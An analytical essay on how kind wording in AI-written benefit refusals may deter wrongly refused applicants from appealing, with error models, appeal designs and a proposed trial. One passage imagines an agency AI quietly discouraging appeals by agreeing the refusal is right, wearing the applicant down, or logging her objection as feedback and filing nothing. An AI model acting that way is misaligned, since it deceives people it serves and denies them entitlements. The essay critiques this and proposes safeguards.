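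Students who had made their case were more confident of winning, by about 0.6 standard deviations. They also rated the procedure slightly fairer, at 6.88 on an eight-point scale compared with 6.48. Giving everyone a say can't improve everyone's chances when only half can win, so some of this confidence had to be misplaced. In fact, nobody's explanation helped at all, because the researchers never graded the ideas and chose the winners at random. (They paid everyone in the end.)

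The extra confidence did not, however, explain the higher fairness ratings. In a second study with 355 people, those who had a say rated the procedure fairer than those whom the experimenter had openly denied one, and feeling valued explained this difference. Feeling valued did not explain the smaller difference between people who had a say and people who never heard of the possibility. This partly supports the defenders of fair process, since wanting to feel valued is not a mistake. But the students also overestimated their chances, and the evaluation they rated as fair never took place.

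### Replies to the objection

The most common reply is that the objection is patronising. A scholar who tells welfare clients that they only think they are satisfied claims to understand their lives better than they do, and can dismiss any disagreement in the same way. Fox concedes that people have used the concept carelessly and that it can obscure a long history of resistance. He still thinks it is worth testing, because psychologists routinely help individuals give up harmful false beliefs.

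In a more specific reply that Fox quotes, Tyler says researchers on fair procedure can't tell whether people ought to be dissatisfied, because "a person may lose because her case is without merit." This is a good reason not to infer injustice from an unfavourable result, but it has much less force where the rules give a definite answer that someone can check. The parent earns about $3,207 a month and the limit is $4,200, which can be established without a theory of justice. Fox also mentions a proposal by Ron Cohen, another writer on justice, to ask what people would find fair if existing myths and power did not distort their views. Answering that for a whole economy requires a great deal of imagination, but in the parent's case it takes only a minute to recheck the payslip.

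MacCoun also considers that coming to terms with bad news may be healthy. Psychologists distinguish changing one's circumstances from adjusting to them, and people need to be able to do both. Comfort is clearly good for the parent who earns too much for the subsidy. A parent whose payslip was misread can still change her circumstances during the 30 days in which she can appeal, so comfort that stops her from appealing costs her the subsidy. After the deadline, the same words can do much less harm.

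People may also be harder to fool than the objection implies. MacCoun describes research by Linda Skitka and a colleague in which participants judged a criminal verdict. Fair procedure affected their opinion when the case was ambiguous, but when they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however well the authorities had conducted the trial. If this applies to benefits decisions, kindness would work mainly on people who cannot tell whether the agency is right. A refusal would still annoy a parent who had already noticed the wrong figure, even if the agency worded it nicely.

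None of these replies settles the matter for every decision, and MacCoun thinks researchers should stop treating it as purely philosophical. They can check whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what it does. For the warm notices, researchers could ask refused applicants how likely it is that the agency has their income right, then compare the answers with their payslips. If the kind wording raised confidence equally whether the agency's figure was right or wrong, it would have misled the applicants whose figure was wrong.

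### Counting the errors that remain

An agency that wants to know how many wrong refusals survive its appeals process can use a simple formula:

U = N × e × (1 − a × r)

U is the number of uncorrected errors, N is the number of refusals, e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and r is the share of those appeals that succeed. The share of errors that appeals correct is a times r, and the rest remain uncorrected.

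Suppose the childcare agency refuses 10,000 applications and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Reviewers uphold 80% of appeals from wrongly refused people and none from anyone else. With the current letter, 20% of wrongly refused people appeal, and 160 of their 200 appeals succeed. The agency also receives 450 appeals from rightly refused people (5% of 9,000), all of which fail. It therefore handles 650 appeals and leaves 840 wrong refusals uncorrected.

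The agency then tries two warmer letters. Notice A persuades some rightly refused people not to appeal, lowering that group's appeal rate to 2%, and has no effect on people who were wrongly refused. Notice B makes both groups 40% less likely to appeal.

| Letter | Appeals by wrongly refused | Appeals by rightly refused | All appeals | Successful appeals | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
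| Current | 200 | 450 | 650 | 160 | 840 |
| Notice A | 200 | 180 | 380 | 160 | 840 |
| Notice B | 120 | 270 | 390 | 96 | 904 |

Both notices cut the workload by about 40%, so a manager who looked only at the number of appeals would see almost no difference between them. But notice A spared 270 people a pointless appeal without harming anyone else, while notice B left 64 more families without a subsidy they were entitled to.

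The number of successful appeals does differ, so the agency should at least count those. But a fall from 160 to 96 could also mean that fewer people were wrongly refused. Suppose the letter has no effect on wrongly refused people, but better software has cut wrong refusals from 1,000 to 600. A fifth of those people appeal and 80% of them win, which again makes 96 successful appeals. If 270 rightly refused people also appeal, the agency's appeal records are identical to those under notice B, but only 504 errors remain instead of 904.

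To tell these situations apart, someone has to re-examine refusals that nobody appealed, of which there are 9,610 in both cases. If independent staff checked 1,000 at random, they would expect to find about 92 errors under notice B and about 50 if the software had improved. Under notice A they would find about 83, which is too close to 92 for the audit alone to distinguish the two notices. The agency would have to combine the audit with its count of successful appeals. It would then see that it had corrected about 16% of all errors under notice A but only about 10% under notice B. The audit should also include some failed appeals, since reviewers in this example wrongly reject one in five valid ones.

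The mass review in Michigan, which reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, shows how much such a check can uncover. Ranchordás (2022) notes in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* that Michigan's software sent people multiple-choice questionnaires and that the wording of its notices could lead them to admit fraud by accident. In such a case, an auditor who read only the file would have found an admission of fraud. Rereading the document is enough to catch a misread payslip, but for other errors the auditor may have to contact the applicant or the employer.

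Contacting people would also help explain why they didn't challenge a decision. Ranchordás reports that Michigan's notices went to old addresses and to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and that the agency left over 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered. A warm tone can't explain the silence of people who never saw the notice. Auditors can establish that a refusal was wrong, but they would have to ask the applicant whether she agreed with it, gave up or never knew about it.

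The formula also implies that wording hardly matters when r is very low. Ranchordás describes how Dutch tax authorities, using algorithms, wrongly treated some 26,000 families as childcare benefit fraudsters between 2011 and 2021, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unreported change in income. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. For years, judges overwhelmingly sided with the tax office, so r was very low and more appeals would have corrected few of the errors.

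### When soothing words wrong someone

The 64 extra families under notice B are worse off, but that alone doesn't prove that the agency has wronged them. The case that it has can be set out in five premises:

1. A wrongly refused parent is entitled to the subsidy and has a right to get the refusal corrected.
2. An agency with this power over her should not discourage her from using that right unless it gives her a good reason, such as evidence that the refusal is correct.
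3. Kind wording gives her no such reason, because it has no bearing on whether the agency read her payslip correctly.
4. The kind wording leads her not to appeal when she otherwise would have.
5. The agency knows this, or could easily find out, and could prevent it at little cost.

If all five are true, the agency wrongs her even if everything in the letter is true and reading it makes her feel better.

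The premise about entitlement is secure in the payslip case but weaker for a worker whose contract lets the employer assign shifts freely. The argument fails unless kindness reduces valid appeals, which is still untested for AI.

The most serious difficulty is with the idea that only good reasons should discourage an appeal. A cold letter also influences people for reasons unrelated to their payslips. Some of Lens's clients appealed partly because they felt insulted, and an agency surely doesn't have to insult people to keep its appeal rate up. No tone is neutral, so it is hard to say whether the warm letter suppresses appeals or the cold one inflates them. The best answer is probably that the agency owes the parent an easy way to find and correct the mistake, whatever tone it chooses. On this view, a kind letter may remove the anger that would have driven her to appeal, but the agency is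 at fault if it soothes her without giving her something better to act on.

Even judged only by total benefit, notice B is hard to defend if we leave aside the comfort it gives and the agency's savings. It spares people the trouble of appealing, but of the 260 appeals it prevents compared with the current letter, 64 would have succeeded. The notice would do more good than harm only if making an appeal were as bad for an applicant as losing about a quarter of the subsidy, which is implausible for a form that takes about an hour.

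Three cases help to show what the argument does and does not condemn.

A human caseworker refuses the parent after misreading her payslip. He is sincerely sorry, and she likes him so much that she lets the matter drop. She loses as much as under notice B, but he has hardly wronged her, because he doesn't know that his kindness has this effect. His kindness is also some evidence that he would look again if she asked. In a study of recorded medical appointments that MacCoun cites, family doctors who had never faced a malpractice claim spent longer with patients, explained more and asked for their opinions more often than doctors who had. Their patients may have complained less because they liked these doctors, but doctors who listen may also make fewer mistakes. The caseworker would be harder to excuse if he noticed that the clients he comforted never appealed and still didn't tell them they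 could.

The clearest wrong is tuning an AI to reduce complaints. The agency tries many wordings and keeps whichever produces the fewest appeals. Even if it doesn't intend to silence anyone and every sentence is true, it has chosen a target that improves when valid appeals disappear. In the example above, the agency would choose notice A, with 380 appeals, over notice B, with 390. But if notice B cut appeals by 45% instead of 40%, it would produce about 358, and the agency would choose it even though 912 errors would remain. Institutions have a financial reason to choose such targets. MacCoun reports an estimate by Lind and colleagues that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal if workers had felt they were treated honestly and respectfully when they were dismissed.

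Tuning for warmth can also change what an AI tells people. Shi and colleagues reprint an instruction researchers have used to make models warmer. Under it, the model should transform only its communication style, but should also offer "sincere reassurance" when users face challenges. An AI that reassures a refused applicant can easily suggest the refusal is correct. But tone and content can be kept separate. In the experiments behind *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), even the chatbot that told users they were in the wrong had instructions to stay polite, respectful and empathic. The effects named in the title therefore probably come more from the AI's agreement than from its manner.

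Telling applicants that the agency designed its AI to keep them calm might not be enough to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw a chatbot that took their side in a personal matter, but did not reduce its influence. That chatbot had not refused its users anything, so a label might work better on applicants who have been refused and already have a reason to be suspicious.

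Suppose an AI tells the parent, "I'm sorry, I know this is hard news. I used a monthly income of $5,920. If that doesn't match your payslip, I can file an appeal for you now." The argument doesn't apply here, because the offer gives her a figure to check and removes nearly all the effort of appealing. Even if the sympathy discourages a few people from appealing, the offer should lead many more to do so. It also makes it easier to tell why someone doesn't appeal. Someone who has seen the figure and turns down the offer has probably accepted the decision, though she may still be afraid of annoying the agency or too quick to trust its AI.

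### Empathy that changes the decision

Ranchordás makes a strong case for empathy in government. She defines empathy as the ability to acknowledge, understand and respond to other people's situations, including the difficulties they face. Officials used to overlook a first mistake or a late form, but automated systems tend to apply the rule regardless. This does the most harm to people who are ill, poor, old or bad with computers, because they make more mistakes and find them harder to fix.

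Some of the empathy she proposes comes before any decision. Agencies should ask whether a service needs automating at all, keep an alternative for people who can't use it online, and offer more than an automatic email when the result could change someone's life. She points to Estonia, where the government sends new parents a proposal for the benefits they are due, and they only have to confirm it instead of applying.

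She wants authorities to have a duty, after making a decision, to forgive and help people in exceptional circumstances. They might accept a late appeal, allow more time for evidence, hold another hearing or make the agency prove its software's findings. Precedents include a 2011 US Supreme Court ruling for a mentally ill veteran who had missed a 120-day appeal deadline by 15 days, and the right to make a first mistake that France introduced in 2018. In 2020 the Dutch Council of State also accepted that special circumstances can excuse a late appeal by someone using a government website.

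Warmth cues play a small part in Ranchordás's proposal. Ranchordás mentions sympathetic phrases in official letters as one way to make government more human, but almost all of the proposed measures keep people from losing time, evidence or a hearing. Each of these measures improves a different part of the formula. Paying benefits without an application prevents some wrong refusals, accepting late appeals lets more wrongly refused people challenge the decision, and making the agency prove its figures helps more of those challenges succeed.

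She takes seriously the usual objections that empathy can make decisions less predictable and allow favouritism, and that officials may feel it mainly for people like themselves. She would limit the exceptions and base them on evidence, so that officials use empathy to understand a case from several sides and don't simply follow their feelings. This reduces the risk of favouritism but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide whose circumstances are exceptional. She is also wary of software that imitates empathy by detecting emotions and appearing to share them, because it could manipulate both citizens and officials.

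The parent whose payslip was misread made no mistake that needs forgiving. But if a kind letter had reassured her and she noticed the wrong figure only after five weeks, she would have missed the 30-day deadline to appeal. An agency that forgave late appeals could still correct its error.

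## Designs that keep AI decisions open to appeal

Accepting a late appeal helps the parent only if she eventually notices the wrong figure. An agency can also design the refusal so that she notices the error in time and can object with little effort. It could choose a design based on what applicants say they prefer, what they rate as fair, or how many wrong refusals the design corrects. These criteria can favor different designs, and researchers have studied preferences and fairness ratings far more than corrections.

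### What people want from a review

In a choice experiment published in 2022, Henrietta Lyons and three colleagues asked people to choose between different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. The type of review and its speed weighed more with rejected borrowers than who the reviewer was, according to Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

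Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggested in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people want control over a review to improve their chances, and that they may prefer a human partly because they see one as easier to influence than software. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. Talking to the reviewer mattered to them because it let them influence the result and make sure the reviewer understood. This is close to what Thibaut and Walker called process control. But someone who earns too much for the subsidy would want to influence the reviewer just as much as the parent whose payslip was misread, so the preference doesn't show which reviewer makes fewer mistakes.

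Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether people want safeguards because they correct errors. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems in each of eight rounds. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered each of four safeguards: an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human, and an independent audit for bias. Job seekers were about 27 percentage points more likely to pick a system if a human was involved in the decision, nearly as large an effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. An appeal added about 16 points, an explanation and the option of a human evaluation 13 each, and an audit 7.

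Job seekers valued an appeal about as much in systems that made three times as many mistakes. The difference was less than three points, and Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that a change of up to five would be too small to matter. If job seekers wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more in the systems that made more, so the researchers conclude that people may value procedure partly for its own sake. Job seekers may also have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes, since the descriptions gave no information about how often appeals succeeded. Either way, people might find an appeal that rarely corrects anything about as attractive as one that works.

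The experiment also included two kinds of human involvement that differ greatly for anyone the AI wrongly rejects. In one, the AI made suggestions and a human decided. In the other, the AI screened the applicants and a human chose among those who passed, so nobody reviewed the people it had screened out. Job seekers preferred the first arrangement by only three points, and the gap did not widen as wrongful rejections became more common. An agency that relied on such preferences could put its staff where they would never see a wrongful refusal.

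These were choices on a screen, and the safeguards were free to use. Job seekers can also apply elsewhere, but the parent has nowhere else to apply for a state subsidy.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

A right to appeal does not always improve how people see a decision. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues compared several appeal designs for social media moderation, and none made the process seem fairer than having no appeal.

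In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional process for approving a home or holiday loan. They varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations raised perceived informational fairness and the right to contest raised perceived procedural fairness, whatever the loan was for. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either.

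Even with an appeal, participants could still give poor ratings to their chance to be heard and their influence over the outcome, so an appeal form does not always make people feel that somebody will listen. In further analyses, human oversight seemed to make the process look less consistent and more open to bias, which fits Choi and Chao's finding that people see AI as impartial.

The human in that study supervised only the cases in which the AI had low confidence. An AI that mistakes a year-to-date total for a month's pay may do so with high confidence, so such a supervisor might never see the parent's file. A later study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), compared full automation with a human and an AI deciding together. The researchers interviewed 21 people who rent out homes to holidaymakers, then showed 223 participants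 a city's system for detecting illegal holiday lets. Participants saw the human and AI together as more capable and more benevolent than the AI alone, and probably as more honest.

People seemed to judge the process fairer when a human was present because they saw the decision maker as more able and more honest. The researchers did not find that benevolence, the quality a warmth cue signals, played the same role. If this holds for refusals, an agency would improve perceived fairness more by showing that a competent person can correct the decision than by sounding kind. But participants did not have to find out whether the human could correct anything.

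### How often reviews correct decisions

The best evidence on corrections still comes from health insurance. In New York, the share of insurers' refusals overturned on appeal rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to a JAMA study reported by Healthcare Dive. The rise could be good news, if patients and doctors have become better at appealing, or it could mean that insurers have made more bad decisions.

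Patients' own reports are less encouraging. In the 2025 survey behind the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, 21% of the 4,589 privately insured adults said that an insurer had refused to cover care for them or a family member in the past year. Among those who challenged a refusal to approve care in advance, 30% got the recommended care, a quarter got approval for something else, and a third were refused again. A reversal rate that counts partial successes would combine the first two groups, although the second did not get what their doctor had ordered.

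About half of the people in the survey had challenged the refusal, whereas patients or doctors appealed only 11.5% of denials in Medicare Advantage. The survey covers younger people with different insurance, and its figure may also be higher because people forget refusals they never fought or count an angry phone call as a challenge. Those who didn't appeal often thought it would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, also blames low appeal rates partly on insurers' statements being hard to understand.

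This section compares six designs an agency could adopt, each addressing a different reason why a wrong refusal goes uncorrected.

### Starting the appeal in the same conversation

If an AI assistant tells the parent about the refusal and can file an appeal as soon as she objects, she no longer needs to find out whether she has the right to appeal or which office to contact. Removing such small obstacles can make a large difference. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites research from Boston, where residents' reports to the city rose by 33% after it introduced an app for requesting services.

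The agency would also get more appeals from people it had correctly refused. These would add work, but checking one figure against one payslip should be quick.

The AI could keep the parent from appealing by agreeing that she probably earns too much, explaining the rules until she gives up, or thanking her for her "feedback" and filing nothing. The agency can guard against this by fixing the wording of the offer of an appeal so that the model can't rephrase it, and by treating any statement that a figure is wrong as an appeal. The assistant should file the appeal before discussing its chances and give her a dated receipt. People who use the telephone or the post need an equally short route, or the design will mostly help those who are already comfortable online.

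### A second review that nobody has to request

An automatic second review helps even the parent who never opens the letter. Medicare Advantage plans must already send some refusals to an outside reviewer even if the patient doesn't ask. The agency could do the same with every refusal before it takes effect.

Having a person review the AI's decisions takes a lot of staff time, and the reviewer may add little. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendation they were supposed to check, and an experiment in which people who intervened made the system less accurate. The reviewer also has only the file, while a parent whose payslip was misread knows what she earns. A second AI would be cheaper, but if it resembles the first, it may misread the payslip in the same way.

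A narrower version looks more promising. The year-to-date figure on the parent's payslip is exactly four times her pay for the period, as it would be after four fortnightly paydays. Ordinary software could detect that the AI had used the year-to-date figure and hold the refusal until a person had looked at it. Such checks catch only mistakes someone has thought of, so the agency would have to add new checks as appeals reveal other mistakes.

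The agency should also be careful about how it advertises the second review. Telling the parent that "two separate checks confirmed your income" would reassure them even more than a kind sentence, and would be just as misleading if both checks had used the wrong figure.

### Paying until the review is over

Some people win an appeal too late for it to help them. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 41% of people who could not get advance approval said their care was delayed, and 28% said a health problem got worse. Of those who challenged such a refusal and had received an answer, nearly 80% had waited at least two weeks for it. In focus groups, some patients said that while they waited for the insurer, their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors. One man, Oscar, paid for his laboratory tests because he was afraid and did not know how the bill might affect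 his credit.

Continuing payments until the review is over, as *Goldberg* requires for some American benefits, protects people who already receive those benefits. Suppose the agency decided to end existing subsidies of $600 a month per person, and 450 of the people who appealed no longer qualified. If each review took two months, the agency would pay $540,000 to people who were not entitled to it. Halving the review time would halve that cost, which gives the agency a reason to decide appeals quickly. An agency that stops payments before the review instead saves money for every week it delays.

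Continuing payments during an appeal can fail as a safeguard if the agency demands the money back from everyone who loses. A family with a valid case may then decide not to appeal because it can't risk a debt. Continued payment also doesn't help the parent in the running example, who has no subsidy yet, and backdating hers would not recover a lost childcare place. A provisional subsidy for a few weeks would help her keep the place, but some payments would go to people who turn out not to qualify.

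### A human reviewer with time and authority

Staff shortages threaten every design that depends on human staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop for AI tasks was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, with continuous monitoring and minimal access to other systems. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans involved.

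Rojas, whose department oversees food assistance, was talking about AI in government computer systems, not benefit appeals. His argument is strongest against having a person check everything an AI does. Reviewing only the decisions that people contest takes much less time, and the reviewer can use the applicant's objection to decide where to look. An agency that can't manage even this should not present its decisions as open to appeal.

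The reviewer needs the original payslip, not just the AI's summary of it, and permission to change the decision without asking the official who made it. It would also help if the reviewer worked out the parent's income before seeing the AI's figure. Quotas can undo these safeguards, as the pressure on staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs suggests. To check whether reviewers are examining cases properly, the agency could slip test cases with known mistakes into their work and count how many they catch.

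### Help from outside the agency

An independent adviser can tell the parent that she is likely to win, which the agency may not want to tell her. Most of the people in Lens's Suffolk County study who did not appeal had nobody to tell them this.

Patients can now use AI for part of the work of appealing an insurance denial. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) describes patients who use it against insurers that use AI themselves. The tools in *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) include a free one that writes appeal letters and another that costs about $40 per appeal. If a California regulator has overturned a similar denial, such a tool can reuse the regulator's reasoning in the patient's letter. POZ reported on an app by Sheer Health that lets people connect their insurance account, upload bills and claims, and ask what their policy covers. These tools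 help people find grounds for an appeal, which a sympathetic letter from the insurer does not do.

If appeals become very easy to write, agencies may get more than they can handle. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 countries in which officials or other reputable sources blamed AI for more, longer or more complex requests to government. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Some letters there ran to more than 4,000 pages, and there was no evidence that claimants' chances had improved. The collection can't show how much of any increase AI caused, and some increases began before ChatGPT was released. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in 2026 that British public bodies were also struggling with an "AI clog" of complaints.

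Fees and other obstacles are the quickest way to reduce the number of appeals, and governments had already added some in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues warn that these mostly deter people who are poor, vulnerable or bad with computers. A fee would also deter the parent, but it would have little effect on a determined person with a hopeless case. It would be better to change the form so that it asks only which fact is wrong and what document proves it. Someone who sends a 4,000-page letter would then gain nothing by it, and the parent could answer in one line without AI.

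Advisers are most useful if they also tell people when they have no case. An AI can do this if it asks for evidence, such as a payslip, before it drafts an appeal. An AI that writes a confident letter for every user wastes reviewers' time and raises false hopes. AI advisers may also invent legal rules, and users have to trust a private company with their payslips or medical records.

### Auditing refusals that nobody appealed

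Of all the safeguards in the hiring experiment, job seekers valued an independent audit least, perhaps because it gives individual applicants nothing they can use. Wang and colleagues asked about audits for bias, but people might feel the same about an audit that re-examines a random sample of refusals that weren't appealed. Such an audit can still help people whom appeal processes miss, including those who never received the refusal letter.

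The audit corrects only the mistakes in the sample unless the agency acts on what it finds. For example, if half of the mistakes come from one employer's payslip layout, the agency should search all its files for that layout and reopen those cases. The audit will achieve little if the auditors only reread the AI's summary, or if the agency can ignore the result. Publishing the error rate would make the result harder to ignore.

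### What the designs would do in one agency

The table compares the designs using the earlier example of a childcare agency with 10,000 refusals, 1,000 of them wrong. It starts from the same appeal and reversal rates as before and changes one thing at a time. The rates are invented, so the results aren't predictions for a real agency, but they show what each design depends on.

| Change | Assumption | Cases reviewed | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left |
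|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Current letter: 20% of the wrongly refused and 5% of the rightly refused appeal | 650 | 160 | 840 |
| Appeal in the same conversation | 60% of the wrongly refused and 15% of the rightly refused appeal | 1,950 | 480 | 520 |
| Second review of every refusal | It finds half of the mistakes; people can still appeal | 10,550 | 580 | 420 |
| Better human reviewers | They reverse 95% of wrong refusals instead of 80% | 650 | 190 | 810 |
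| Adviser who turns away weak cases | 40% of the wrongly refused and 5% of the rightly refused appeal | 850 | 320 | 680 |
| AI that drafts an appeal for anyone | 40% of both groups appeal | 4,000 | 320 | 680 |
| Audit of 500 unappealed refusals | Auditors find every mistake in the sample | 1,150 | 203 | 797 |

Continued payments are missing because they reduce the harm done during a review, not necessarily the number of mistakes.

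Better reviewers make little difference here because so few wrongly refused people reach them. The two kinds of help with drafting correct the same number of mistakes, but the AI that helps everyone creates nearly five times as much work for reviewers. If each review takes 20 minutes, appeals in the same conversation would take 650 hours a year, well under half of one full-time job. Reviewing every refusal would take about 3,500 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. An agency short of staff should probably begin with the easy appeal, add automatic checks for known mistakes and pay for a small audit. It should reconsider if the audit finds that most wrongly refused people still do not appeal.

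### Where warmth belongs in the notice

None of these designs requires a cold tone. Warm wording is a problem when it takes the place of facts the parent could check, or when it makes her more confident in a decision that may be wrong. It could be useful if it makes her less afraid to object. A revised notice might read:

> We are sorry to tell you that we have refused your application for a childcare subsidy. We know how much a family can depend on childcare. Our AI system read your payslip of 27 February and recorded a monthly income of $5,920, which is above the $4,200 limit for a family of two (state childcare rules, section 12). **Please compare $5,920 with your payslip.** Our AI system can make mistakes, such as taking your total pay for the year so far as your pay for one month. **If the figure looks wrong, reply WRONG by 4 April.** That is all you need to do to appeal. You can also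 appeal for any other reason by replying to this letter or calling the number above. We will confirm your appeal the same day. A caseworker who has not worked on your application will check the payslip itself and can change the decision. You will have an answer within ten working days. If you qualify, we will pay the subsidy from the day you applied. Please don't worry about troubling us. We would much rather check again than refuse you by mistake. An appeal will not affect any other benefit you receive. For free advice from someone outside this agency, call the advice line below.

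The notice states the decision before the sympathy so that a hurried reader can't miss it. It also names the document and one way the AI might have misread it, which is more useful to the parent than an account of how the model works. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that common methods of explaining AI decisions give people only limited insight into whether a decision is correct. It also distinguishes contesting a decision, which a person does because she thinks it is wrong, from "recourse", which means changing her situation to get a better result next time. "You would qualify if you earned less than $4,200" is advice about recourse. The parent already earns less than that and needs to know that the agency thinks otherwise.

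An adviser can check the reference to section 12. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) tested a way of checking explanations on California's food assistance programme. It warns that an explanation can sound plausible while leaving out the required legal authority or misstating the conditions for a benefit.

"Please don't worry about troubling us" is still only a warmth cue, but unlike the good wishes in the earlier warm notices, it is about the appeal. It might help someone who is reluctant to bother an agency that has been polite to her. The next sentences are promises the agency has to keep. If an appeal takes two months, or if a caseworker holds it against her, the friendly wording is deceptive.

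Naming one likely mistake in the notice could lead people to overlook others, such as a wrong family size. Some people whom the agency correctly refused will also reply WRONG, either out of hope or because they confuse pay before tax with pay after tax. Nobody knows yet whether the kind sentences help, so the agency should test them before sending the notice to everyone.

### A trial before the agency adopts it

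The trial needs three versions because the new notice differs from the current letter in much more than tone. For refusals it was going to send anyway, the agency would randomly assign each applicant the current letter, the new notice, or the new notice without its warmth cues. Comparing the two new versions would show the effect of warmth, and comparing them with the current letter would show whether the facts and the easy appeal help.

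The main outcome is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal before the deadline. After the deadline, independent staff who don't know which version each person received would re-examine every refusal in the trial to identify the wrong ones. They would also phone a sample of applicants in case the file doesn't show the mistake. If they did this earlier, they would have to either correct wrong decisions before people had a chance to appeal or knowingly leave those decisions in place. The agency would backdate payments to the day of application for everyone it had wrongly refused, whether or not they had appealed.

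An agency has good reason to keep kind wording if it makes people feel better and does not stop the wrongly refused from appealing, even if it does not increase appeals. The trial should therefore be large enough to rule out a serious drop in appeals. Suppose half of the wrongly refused appeal when they get the plain new notice, and the agency wants to rule out a fall of ten percentage points. If warmth has no effect, the trial would need about 390 wrongly refused people per version for the usual 80% chance of ruling out that fall. If one refusal in ten is wrong, that means about 3,900 refusals per version. The difference between the current letter and the new notices should be much larger, so 1,000 refusals would be enough for the group that gets the current letter.

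The whole trial would need about 8,800 refusals, fewer than the agency sends in a year. Re-examining them at 20 minutes each would take nearly 3,000 hours, which would be the main expense.

The agency should choose the ten-point limit with care, because a drop of that size among 1,000 wrongly refused people would mean 100 fewer appeals and, at the current reversal rate, 80 more families without a subsidy they are entitled to. Ruling out a five-point drop would halve that risk but require about four times as many participants, so the agency might have to run the trial jointly with other states.

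Before the trial starts, the agency should publish the rule it will use to choose a notice. A reasonable rule would be to adopt the warm notice only if more wrongly refused people appeal with it than with the current letter, the trial rules out a ten-point drop in their appeals compared with the plain version, and reviewers answer within the promised ten days. If warmth reduces valid appeals by more than ten points, the agency should send the plain version, even if applicants prefer the warm one. Satisfaction and the total number of appeals are worth recording, but neither should determine which notice the agency sends. The agency should also compare results for people who read the notice in another language, are disabled or have no internet access, because an average could hide a group that stopped appealing.

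A result for a fixed letter might not apply to an AI assistant, which can phrase each reply differently. The agency would have to test the assistant separately and search its conversations for people who objected to a figure but never got an appeal receipt. It would also have to repeat the test when it replaced the model, since the new one might sound just as friendly but be less likely to file the appeal.
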